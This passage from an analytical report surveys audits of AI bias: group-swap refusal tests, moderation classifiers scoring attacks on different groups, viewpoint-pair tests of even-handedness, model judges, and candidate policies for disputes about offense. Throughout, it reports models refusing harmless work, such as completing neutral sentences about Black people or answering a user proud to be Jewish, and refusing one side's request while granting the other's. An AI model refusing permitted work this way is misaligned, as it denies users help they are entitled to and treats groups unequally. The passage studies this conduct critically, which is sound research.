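| In the benign half | Muslim about Christian | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| In the malicious half | Christian about Muslim | 50% | 96% | 73% |
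| In the malicious half | Muslim about Christian | 50% | 70% | 60% |

If the gap is in the benign half, the models overprotect Muslims, and developers should let them write more harmless jokes. If it is in the malicious half, the models underprotect Christians, and developers should make them refuse more attacks. Kim and colleagues think a fair model would write the benign jokes and refuse the malicious ones, regardless of who told them. It would refuse exactly half of these requests in each direction, so its ARR would be zero.

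### When every request is abusive

An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by sending only requests that the model should refuse. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 templates from an existing safety dataset that each asked for harmful text about a group. They filled each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The requests involved no speaker, so only the target group changed. Under almost any policy, a higher refusal rate is better here, and a gap between groups means that the models protect some groups too little.

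| Attribute | Most protected | Least protected |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists, followed by atheists and Christians |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and the French |
| Gender | Trans men and trans women | Men and women |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual people |

The models mostly gave more protection to groups that have faced more discrimination. Taoists are an exception. They are a small minority in most English-speaking countries, yet every model protected them least. Khorramrouz and Levy did not study the causes, but developers may train models hardest on the kinds of hostility they see most often. If so, the small religion in the satire case could get as little protection as Taoists, even if its followers often lose jobs because of their faith.

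GPT-4o was the exception on gender. Its answers differed somewhat between the five gender groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.087). If GPT-4o treated the groups alike, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 9 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o treated the groups identically, but with 800 requests per group, any real difference was probably small.

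The result is also narrower than it looks. Kim and colleagues tested requests that named a speaker as well as a target, half of them benign. GPT-4o had a 25-point gap between jokes men told about women and jokes women told about men. A model that is even-handed about whom it will help a user attack can apparently still be uneven about who may tell a joke.

Khorramrouz and Levy used models to label most of the answers without a standard refusal phrase. When checked against human labels, the method was very good at recognizing full refusals but poor at telling full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer. The refusal rates are therefore the most trustworthy part of the study. They ran each request only once, and all three models are badly out of date.

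### When the request is harmless

At the other extreme, an auditor can send requests that no sensible policy forbids, so that any refusal is a mistake. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models with downloadable weights refused benign prompts and how often they complied with abusive ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a high refusal rate is very weak evidence that a model protects anyone.

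The models refused benign prompts about some groups more often than others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 percent of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12 percent of those that mentioned Latinos. A slightly older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that its answer might seem discriminatory. The models were often weaker at blocking attacks on disabled people. Al Hasan and Biswas mostly compared different prompts about each group, not one prompt with the name changed, and they had to correct for some groups appearing in more of the abusive prompts. Their comparisons between groups are therefore less controlled than a true swap.

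Models sometimes refuse even when asked to remove abuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which nine models had to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language. Mixtral refused 3.7 percent of the time on one dataset and 32.5 percent on another that contained many more names of groups. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the names themselves probably made the models more likely to refuse.

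Evidence from a second language supports this. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 neutral sentences, such as one saying what a certain kind of person is known for, first in English and then in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili. Gemini never refused in either language.

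Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues report a refusal rate of 17.8 percent for "Black person", 11.8 percent for "Asian person" and 8.9 percent for "Jewish person". These percentages are probably shares of the 169 refusals rather than refusal rates for each group, because they almost exactly match 30, 20 and 15 refusals, whereas 17.8 percent of the study's 50 templates is not a whole number. If so, and if each group appeared once in every template, GPT-5.2 refused about 60 percent (30 of 50) of the English sentences about a Black person.

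The English and Swahili sentences were supposed to mean the same thing, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that particular English words triggered the refusals. That is plausible, but they used machine translation, and native speakers found several errors, including an invented word for "Sikh". GPT-5.2 may not have recognized which group some of the Swahili sentences were about. Either way, an auditor who tested only in Swahili would have found no over-refusal. GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in the joke tests, although OpenAI has replaced it too.

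### Judging the same words from different people

The speaker's identity can also affect how a moderation system judges jokes written by others. Kim and colleagues took 400 jokes that mentioned no group and told the models that one kind of person had said them to another. The models then had to classify the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain.

The models labeled the intent malicious 46 percent of the time when an able-bodied person told the jokes to a disabled person, and 21 percent of the time when the roles were reversed. The gaps grew when the jokes disparaged a group neither person belonged to. When a white person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, the models labeled the intent malicious 73 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when the Black person told it to the white person.

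That last difference seems hard to justify, since a Chinese reader has the same reason to object in both cases. Kim and colleagues criticize the models for seldom choosing "uncertain" even though they had almost no information about the speakers. They do not think that models should always judge the two directions alike, because the same remark can mean different things from different people. Feinberg's test counts malice against a speaker, so a moderator that infers malice from someone's identity would get one of the factors wrong before weighing them.

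In a third task, each model played the listener and wrote a reply to the joke. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, partly for how strongly they objected to bias. The scores measure how much disapproval the models expected, though Kim and colleagues call them a measure of social harm. Replies scored higher when the speaker came from a privileged group. The paper gives the largest difference as 1.5 points, but its detailed results for Grok include a difference of 2.2 (4.4 against 2.2). Grok was among the least even-handed models in this task, although it had been the most even-handed in writing jokes. This may be partly because the researchers used a different version of Grok.

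Swap tests on gender have covered more recent models. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) compares answers about the same conflict when the person at fault is a man and when she is a woman. The models were more punitive toward men and used more therapeutic language with women, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably removed the difference. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found a significant gap in eight of ten models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of its two studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 leaned in the opposite direction from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. Newer models still treat swapped groups differently, but not necessarily in the same ways as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

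### How moderation classifiers score attacks on different groups

Auditors can run the same test on moderation classifiers to check whether they miss attacks on a group and whether they flag harmless posts for mentioning the group.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 by replacing the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority in thousands of sentences. All five services gave higher hate scores to sentences about LGBTQ people than to the same sentences about the majority. Sentences about Latinos often received lower scores than the majority versions. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

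The differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. An openly hateful sentence already scores close to the maximum, so the name of the group can't raise the score much. In a separate test without swaps, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jews. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. These services have probably changed since, as Hartmann and colleagues warn.

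Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Each hateful phrase appeared with every group. For attacks on Christians, the average score ranged from 0.59 with GPT-4o and Google's Perspective API to 0.97 with Mistral's moderation service. For the same attacks on "woke people", it ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 with Mistral's.

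Scores from different systems are not directly comparable, because each has its own scale and cut-off. Mistral's service flagged a sentence at about 0.63 and OpenAI's at about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 would lead to removal under OpenAI's but not Mistral's. Comparisons within a system are safer. OpenAI's service gave attacks on Christians an average of 0.81, nearly double its average for attacks on "woke people". That gap may follow the usual rule, since religion is a protected characteristic and a political outlook generally isn't. The same rule may explain why, across all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and attacks based on ideology 0.56.

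A gap between two groups that the rules protect equally is harder to excuse. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, looked for such gaps in September 2026, which makes theirs the most current of these audits. They gave four models 421 sentences, 325 of them hateful, each in seven versions that named women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. For each group they calculated its excess error:

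excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

For example, suppose a model sees seven versions of a hateful sentence, each about a different group, and misses only the ones about women and immigrants. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the error for women is 1 and the average for the other six groups is 1/6, so women's excess error on that sentence is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Averaging this over all the hateful sentences shows whether the model misses attacks on women more often than the same attacks on the other groups.

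Two of the four models missed attacks on women more often than identical attacks on the other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. All four scored above 95 percent for overall accuracy, so a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. When a sentence expressed loathing for trans people, Hy4 Preview typically described it as an attack on a protected group. When the same words were about women, it often called them a personal dislike. Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap barely changed. The definition did not list immigration status, and Hy4 Preview missed more attacks on immigrants after receiving it, noting the omission. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a moderator reading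 them would still get different accounts of the same words depending on the group they targeted.

In the two-reports case, neither changing-room post attacks anyone, but the replies might. A platform that used Hy4 Preview could remove an insult to trans women and keep the same insult to women. Women on the other side of the argument would then have a fair complaint, even though the platform's written rule protected both groups.

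Harmless sentences showed much less of a pattern. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at first seemed to flag far more harmless sentences about Black people than about other groups. Most of those sentences contained slurs that Black speakers had reclaimed, and the test set had no such sentences for several of the other groups. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 points. The audit tested only four models, all from Chinese developers, and used short, artificial sentences. Its seven groups do not include men, white people or Christians, so it can't show whether classifiers protect majorities less.

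### What counting refusals leaves out

Models that refuse equally often can still treat groups very differently when they answer. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), models filled in blanks that paired social groups with flattering or insulting descriptions. They refused 13.6 percent of the insulting pairings about race and 3.4 percent of the flattering ones. When they answered, they almost always chose the stereotypical group. A model might therefore decline to link a low caste with dirt but readily link a high caste with purity, which implies much the same ranking.

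*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that some bias tests discard refusals and score only the remaining answers, so a model that answers politely about one group and refuses to discuss another could pass. An auditor needs to examine both the refusals and the answers.

### When a gap is unfair

Whether a well-measured gap is unfair depends on which meaning of equal treatment one accepts. Under same-answer equality, every consistent gap in this section counts against the model, including the 13-point gap between jokes about Muslims and jokes about Christians.

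This standard assumes that the two versions of a request are equivalent, which they sometimes aren't. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested commercial models with questions about converting from one religion to another and then about converting back. The models were consistently more positive about some conversions than about their reverse. But religions differ in how readily they accept converts and how much they demand of them, so accurate advice might differ too. For that reason, the paper declines to call the result bias.

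Someone who believes in equal security would welcome some of the gaps, such as a stricter standard for jokes about Muslims where Muslims face more discrimination than Christians. But this defense covers only gaps that follow actual disadvantage, and they often don't. The models protected Taoists least of all the religions, some were weak at blocking attacks on disabled people, and two of the newest classifiers were more likely to miss attacks on women. Equal security also doesn't explain why a model should refuse to complete a neutral sentence about a Black person. Such a refusal protects nobody and makes the model less useful to people who want to write about Black lives, many of whom are Black.

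Counterpart equality is the hardest of the three to check by swapping groups. Changing the name of the religion in the former member's request would not show how the assistant treats a believer who wants to satirize former members.

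## Tests that swap one viewpoint for its opposite

An auditor can use a viewpoint-pair test to find out how an assistant treats that believer. She sends the model matched requests from opposite sides of a dispute, such as the believer's and the former member's, and compares the answers. In the changing-room dispute, one user would ask for the best argument for admitting people by sex, and another would ask for the best argument for admitting them by gender identity.

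### Choosing the counterpart

A difference between answers is harder to interpret in a viewpoint-pair test than in a group-swap test, because the viewpoint-pair test changes what the user wants instead of only a name. A model may write a weaker essay for one side because it is biased or because that side has weaker evidence. The changing-room dispute is partly about values, but each side also makes factual claims about danger, and one side may have better evidence for its claims.

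Some auditors keep the topic fixed and reverse the position. Others make the same request about two different subjects, which works only if the subjects are comparable. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compiled 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right in American and Western politics. "Pro-choice" and "pro-life" are natural counterparts, but "systemic racism" and "rugged individualism" are a poor match because hardly anyone on the left wants an essay praising systemic racism. A model that declined to praise systemic racism but praised rugged individualism would look biased toward the right.

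The list also pairs Islam with Christianity, with Islam as the left's subject and Christianity as the right's. That makes some sense in American politics, but many Muslims are socially conservative, and a former Muslim who wants to criticize Islam may be on the left.

### Anthropic's test

In November 2025 Anthropic published an automated test with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and humor. Each pair approaches one contentious topic from two sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

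- Even-handedness is whether both requests get helpful answers of similar depth, with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives is how often an answer includes caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals is how often the model declines.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of answers, compared with 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5 (corrected from the 28 percent Anthropic first published), 34 percent for Grok 4 and 31 percent for Llama 4. Grok 4 almost never refused to answer, and refusal rates were 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 5 percent for Opus 4.1 and 9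 percent for Llama 4.

Refusals can't explain all of Llama 4's low score. If it refused 9 percent of requests, at most 18 percent of pairs contained a refusal. If its score means that 34 percent of pairs failed, then at least 16 percent of pairs failed because the model answered both requests but answered one better than the other.

The comparison between companies is less reliable. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which it says may have affected the results. It also acknowledges that the test mostly covers American politics, evaluates single answers to short requests, and weights every topic equally, however much the public cares about it.

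Later Claude models scored about the same, 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was also working with three outside organizations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

### Criticizing Islam and Christianity

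Phan and colleagues looked for subtler differences. In their leading example, they asked GPT-5.5 for the same kind of attack on Islam and on Christianity. For Christianity, it wrote a numbered list of ten harms, from covering up sexual abuse to political authoritarianism, and ended by noting that the religion has also inspired abolitionists. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion". It offered sample criticisms of blasphemy laws, theocratic governments and extremist movements, and added that Muslims hold widely varying beliefs.

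The refusal is hard to defend because GPT-5.5 wrote much the same attack on Christianity. Muslims face greater hostility in the United States, and a defender of equal security could cite that, but even Waldron would allow attacks on a religion's creed. GPT-5.5 did offer to write a strong secular critique of Islam if the user asked again, so a former Muslim could probably have got on the second request what a former Christian got on the first.

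GPT-5.5 also assigned blame differently in the two answers. It attributed Christian harms to Christianity, its teachings and its authorities, but Muslim harms to particular governments, movements and interpretations. Either approach is reasonable by itself, so a reader who saw only one answer would probably not notice anything wrong.

To measure such differences, Phan and colleagues asked models how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was. They used five wordings, from "Argue that..." to "Tell me how bad... Don't hold back!" This produced 1,000 pairs of requests for each model. GPT-5.5 then graded the answers in two ways.

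For sentiment consistency, it checked both answers together for 38 techniques that could favor one side, such as moralizing about only one subject or demanding more proof for one side's claims. It rated each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The published figures are consistent with scoring these ratings as 100, 50 and 0 percent.

For helpfulness consistency, it read each answer separately and rated it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Refusing, lecturing, adding too many caveats and arguing for the opposite side lowered the rating. Despite its name, this score doesn't compare the two sides. A model would score 50 percent whether it fully helped the left and always refused the right, or partly helped both.

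### Two ways to look consistent

Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can do well on either one without treating the sides fairly. For example, a model that hedges about everything can score well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, came close to this pattern, scoring 48.6 percent for sentiment and 24.4 percent for helpfulness.

Anthropic's system prompt on even-handedness similarly raised Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 percent but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two hardly changed. The instructions seem to have made Claude more balanced mainly by making it more cautious with everyone.

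The opposite shortcut is to accept whatever slant the user asks for. Phan and colleagues say that such a model would score well on helpfulness and badly on sentiment, because each answer would be manipulative. This doesn't quite follow from their grading instructions, which define "no bias" as treating the two subjects symmetrically, so equally fierce attacks on Islam and Christianity should pass. Grok 4.1 Fast's results suggest that they can. When told to argue for a position, it scored 99.5 percent for helpfulness and 71 percent for sentiment, the highest sentiment score of any model on that wording.

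That seems the right result for offense claims, because an assistant that will write one-sided satire for either side treats them alike, even if it upsets both. Whether it should write one-sided satire at all is a separate question.

### Why GPT-5.5 scored both 90 and 38 percent

Phan and colleagues also ran several models on Anthropic's published pairs. The table shows those even-handedness scores beside their own two measures.

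| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Not reported | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Not reported | 31.1% | 82.9% |

Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5 beat GPT-5.5 on both of Phan and colleagues' measures, and Grok 4.1 Fast beat Grok 4.3. Phan and colleagues ran these tests in the spring, and companies have released newer models since then.

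GPT-5.5's 90 and 38 percent are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose it wrote equally long and well-sourced critiques of both religions but blamed Christianity for the harms in one and extremists for the harms in the other. The pair could pass for even-handedness, because both users got a substantial answer, and still fail for sentiment.

The scales differ too. Anthropic's score is roughly the share of pairs that a grader accepts as comparable, whereas the other test takes away half of a pair's marks for sentiment if it has one subtle slant. A model with a slight bias in every pair would score 50 percent, so GPT-5.5, at 38 percent, did somewhat worse on average. Anthropic had already pointed out that the more features a test compares, the fewer models will pass, and that almost none would if both answers had to use "although" in the same place.

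Phan and colleagues also made blunter requests than Anthropic, which mostly asked for work like essays and analysis. They asked for verdicts on paired subjects that are sometimes poor counterparts. GPT-5.5's sentiment score was 43 percent when users asked it to argue or supply evidence, and 27 percent when they told it not to hold back.

For offense claims, the most serious inequality is when one side gets its text and the other gets a refusal or a substitute. Anthropic's measure is designed to detect this, but Phan and colleagues' helpfulness score can miss it. A milder inequality is when one side gets its text with a lecture attached, or with the blame carefully moved elsewhere. Sentiment consistency detects this better, and the treatment of Islam and Christianity suggests that this milder inequality matters in disputes about religion. But the sentiment score also drops because of faults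 that have little to do with offense, such as vague sourcing.

A more suitable measure would use the helpfulness ratings that Phan and colleagues already collect and subtract one side's from the other's:

helpfulness gap = average rating for side A − average rating for side B

The model that fully helps the left and refuses the right would then have the largest possible gap, and the model that half-helps both sides would have none. Reporting the gap alongside the average would show which side gets less help and how much help the model gives overall.

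### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 1,000 requests drawn from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the requests asked how good or bad a position was. For these, the reward depended only on helpfulness and ranged from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct, thoughtful answer.

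The other half simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two comparison answers for each topic, one while secretly slanting it to the left and one while secretly slanting it to the right. Gemini then judged where the trained model's answer fell between them. The reward was:

*r* = (reward for balance) × (reward for helpfulness)

Yuan and colleagues multiplied safety by helpfulness in the same way. The table shows every possible reward.

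| | Broken answer | Fence-sitting answer | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A helpful answer with a slight slant earns a reward of 6, more than a perfectly balanced answer that commits to nothing. So the model can't get the highest reward by hedging or by helping only one side.

After training, Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both scores were higher than those of any of the much larger models in the comparison. Some of the improvement came from training that resembled the test, since both used the same list of 38 techniques and much the same wording. Anthropic's pairs provide better evidence because Phan and colleagues did not train on them. On those pairs, the model's even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent, and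 its refusals fell from 4 percent to none.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for offense. It defines balance as the midpoint between Gemini's two slanted answers, so if Gemini slants further in one direction, the trained model will slant that way too. When Phan and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 for the same job, more than half of its pairs were too alike to use. The training also penalizes every refusal. That is reasonable for requests about tax policy, but a request that demeans believers as people might deserve a refusal, and the training discourages that refusal too.

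### Differences that have nothing to do with viewpoint

Two long answers from the same model will differ somewhat even if the model has no bias. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) measured how much. They gave seven models with downloadable weights descriptions of invented war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. For each of the 5,600 pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the differences between the two answers from 0 to 15.

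The researchers used real enemies, such as Russia and Ukraine, pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and fictional countries. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the others, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. Rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries produced substantial differences on its own. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for those in conflict or tension and 0.57 points for the rest.

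Phan and colleagues report no baseline of this kind, so part of the 62 points that GPT-5.5 lost on sentiment may be ordinary variation. An auditor of the satire case could set a baseline by asking for the same satire twice in slightly different words.

Abboud and colleagues also found that some differences came from refusals to engage. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22 percent of the main pairs, for example by responding that the described events had not happened. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for uneven treatment, partly because it often refused both versions.

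Results also depend on which test is used. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss questionnaire about policy proposals and then official summaries of 48 referendums. On the questionnaire, the eight leading models he compared mostly agreed more with parties on the left. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with parties of the center and center-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referendums.

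Grok 4.20 voted no on 94 percent of the referendums, at about the same rate for progressive and conservative proposals. That is almost perfectly even-handed by the standard of a viewpoint-pair test. But it still favors whichever side prefers the status quo, much as refusing all religious satire favors believers.

Barmettler found that some answers also depended on the language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98 percent of the votes, while Mistral Large did so on only 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time when given short German summaries, but only 13 percent when given the full official booklet. A test of short English requests may therefore reveal little about how a model treats longer requests in other languages.

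### When users say who they are

In most of these tests, the user is anonymous. Real users often mention their religion or politics, as the former member does when she explains what she wants.

In the early study *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 refused to support a political position.

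| Position requested | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 mostly helped people argue for what they already believed. Its refusal rate for the conservative user was 24 percentage points higher on liberal positions than on conservative ones. For the liberal user, it was 36 points higher on conservative positions. Averaged across both users, the refusal rates were 60 percent for conservative positions and 54 percent for liberal ones, so an audit that ignored the user's identity would have found a gap of only 6 points.

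The model also seemed to infer users' politics. It treated older users, men, and fans of football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives. The refusal rates are unnaturally high because Li and colleagues used only requests that GPT-3.5 sometimes refused, and GPT-3.5 also wrote the introductions. The model is also very old, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest.

In a newer study, *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,700 user biographies and followed each with questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. The models had to answer on a five-point scale. Here are the first-attempt refusal rates for two of the models.

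| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4 percent of the time, and none of the user's characteristics changed that by as much as 5 points. Where there was a gap, both models in the table refused conservatives most, whereas with GPT-3.5 the gap had run both ways. But Li and colleagues asked for help with an argument, while the models here were asked for their own opinions, which Anthropic and OpenAI generally don't want them to volunteer on contested subjects. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 percent of the questions about abortion, which may be what Anthropic intended, but it is harder to see why it should refuse more often because the user is conservative.

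When the models did answer, their answers shifted toward the user's politics. On the five-point scale, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education made much less difference.

Wording alone also affected the answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same questions in each side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 17 percent of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4 percent for three closed ones. Two users asking about changing rooms, one writing "trans women" and the other "biological males", might therefore get different answers before either has stated an opinion. Users who already hold a view would tend to have it repeated back to them, and might find the other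 side's complaint of harm even less convincing.

### Models as judges

All of these studies except Barmettler's used language models to grade at least some answers. Having people read thousands of pairs would be very expensive, and the models are consistent. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgments and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent.

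But consistent judgments can still be wrong. Two models may agree because they learned the same assumptions about which groups need protecting, and people may disagree because their politics differ. A model judge that favors a warning about prejudice in a critique of Islam but not in a critique of Christianity will treat the difference as appropriate courtesy. A liberal and a conservative grader might disagree about it, and their disagreement would be useful information for this test.

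Graders also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed, in which one answer only described the issue as complex. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which had the lowest score.

Phan and colleagues had four models regrade their results. GPT-5.5's sentiment score ranged from 27 percent with Gemini as the judge to 42 percent with Claude. On the average of the two measures, GPT-5.5 ranked first among six leading models when it was the judge and fourth under each of the other three. The differences near the top were small, so this may not be favoritism, but it is a good reason not to let a model grade itself. The trained Qwen model's first place is more secure because all four judges agreed on it. Phan and colleagues compared the judges only with each other, not with people.

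The two studies that did use human graders give some reassurance. Abboud and colleagues had two people score 50 pairs. On a random half of these, the people's agreement with each other was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with Claude was 0.69. Hiding the countries' names from Claude barely changed the scores it gave, so any bias for or against particular countries probably had little influence. An auditor could also hide the names of religions, although a critique of blasphemy laws or the Trinity would still reveal which religion it was about.

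Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between people's ratings and the median rating of three model judges. But the 200 answers people rated all came from open-weight models, whose answers the judges agreed on more often. Pairs of judges agreed on which side an answer took 70 to 78 percent of the time for open-weight models, compared with 40 to 58 percent for Claude, GPT and Gemini.

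### How few of the questions involve offense

Most of the topics in these tests are not ones on which people complain of being offended. Of Phan and colleagues' 50 pairs, about six clearly are:

- Islam and Christianity
- atheism and evangelicalism
- LGBTQ+ rights and traditional family values
- Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter
- drag shows and beauty pageants
- femininity and masculinity

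Adding abortion, immigration and four pairs about race or culture would bring the total to twelve. The pairs outside those twelve include Keynes and Friedman, California and Texas, and Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel. Each pair counts equally, so three-quarters of a model's score would still come from subjects that have little to do with offense.

The other tests don't address the problem any more directly. Anthropic includes requests for humor but reports one score for all its tasks and topics, so a model that scored 95 percent for even-handedness could fail every pair about religion if those pairs made up less than 5 percent of the test. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues include LGBT+ rights among their ten subjects, and Abboud and colleagues study wars.

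The missing test would not be expensive. Phan and colleagues needed only 50 pairs of subjects, and an auditor could write 50 pairs of requests from people who say the other side's speech harms them. In one pair, for example, one user would ask for a satire of a religion's doctrines and the other for a satire of the people who left it. The auditor could send each request with and without a sentence identifying the user, and record whether the answer was the satire, a substitute, a lecture or a refusal. Believers and former members could then grade the answers together, since neither group has much reason to trust a grader chosen by the other.

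## Policies an AI system could follow, compared

Such a test would show whether an assistant treats believers and former members alike, but its developer would still have to decide how to treat them. The table lists six policies, written as instructions to a model, and the result of each in both invented cases. The satire is about doctrine, except for the accounts joke, which is about believers themselves.

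| Policy | Instruction | Satire case | Two-reports case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both sides | Decline or remove whatever either group says harms it | No satire of the religion, and none of people who leave it | Remove both posts |
| Help both sides | Give each side whatever you would give the other | Write all of it, and write a believer's satire of former members too | Keep both posts |
| Protect the more vulnerable group | When the claims conflict, favor the group with less power | Cut the accounts joke, and perhaps decline the rest, because the religion is small and its followers lose jobs | Rank women and trans women, then favor the group that ranks as more vulnerable |
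| Criticize ideas, not persons | Allow attacks on beliefs and practices, but no contempt for people on either side | Write it without the accounts joke | Keep both posts, and remove contemptuous replies to either |
| Let the user or operator choose | Follow the business's settings, then the user's, within fixed limits | Write it, unless the business has turned satire off | Let each reader decide whether to see posts on the subject |
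| Leave it to a public process | Apply the rule that a representative group approved | Depends on the group | Depends on the group |

### Refusing both sides

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be perfectly neutral, since even a moderate position is a position. They describe eight ways to come closer to neutrality, of which refusal is the simplest. A model that refuses both sides writes nothing slanted, and users can see immediately that it has refused. The policy suits a company that thinks it should stay out of other people's disputes.

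However, Fisher and colleagues point out that staying out favors whoever is already stronger, and that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning their rights. In the satire case, most believers want no satire at all, so nearly all of the burden falls on the former member. On a platform, the policy also rewards complaints, because anyone who wants to stop discussion of changing rooms would only have to report a post and wait for the other side to report one back.

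Many products, such as a bank's customer service bot, have no reason to discuss either subject, and a defender can argue that a refusal does little damage while other assistants exist. These arguments don't justify the policy for a general writing assistant. They are weaker still for a large platform, where removing both posts deletes what people have already published.

### Helping both sides

This policy takes two forms, depending on what the user wants. If she asks for one side's case, the assistant writes it, and it would write the opposite case for somebody else. Fisher and colleagues describe a related standard, uniform neutrality, under which a model *M* gives about the same answer to a request *x* whatever it knows about the user:

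*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

Here *K* and *L* are two sets of facts about users, such as "left the religion" and "still belongs to it".

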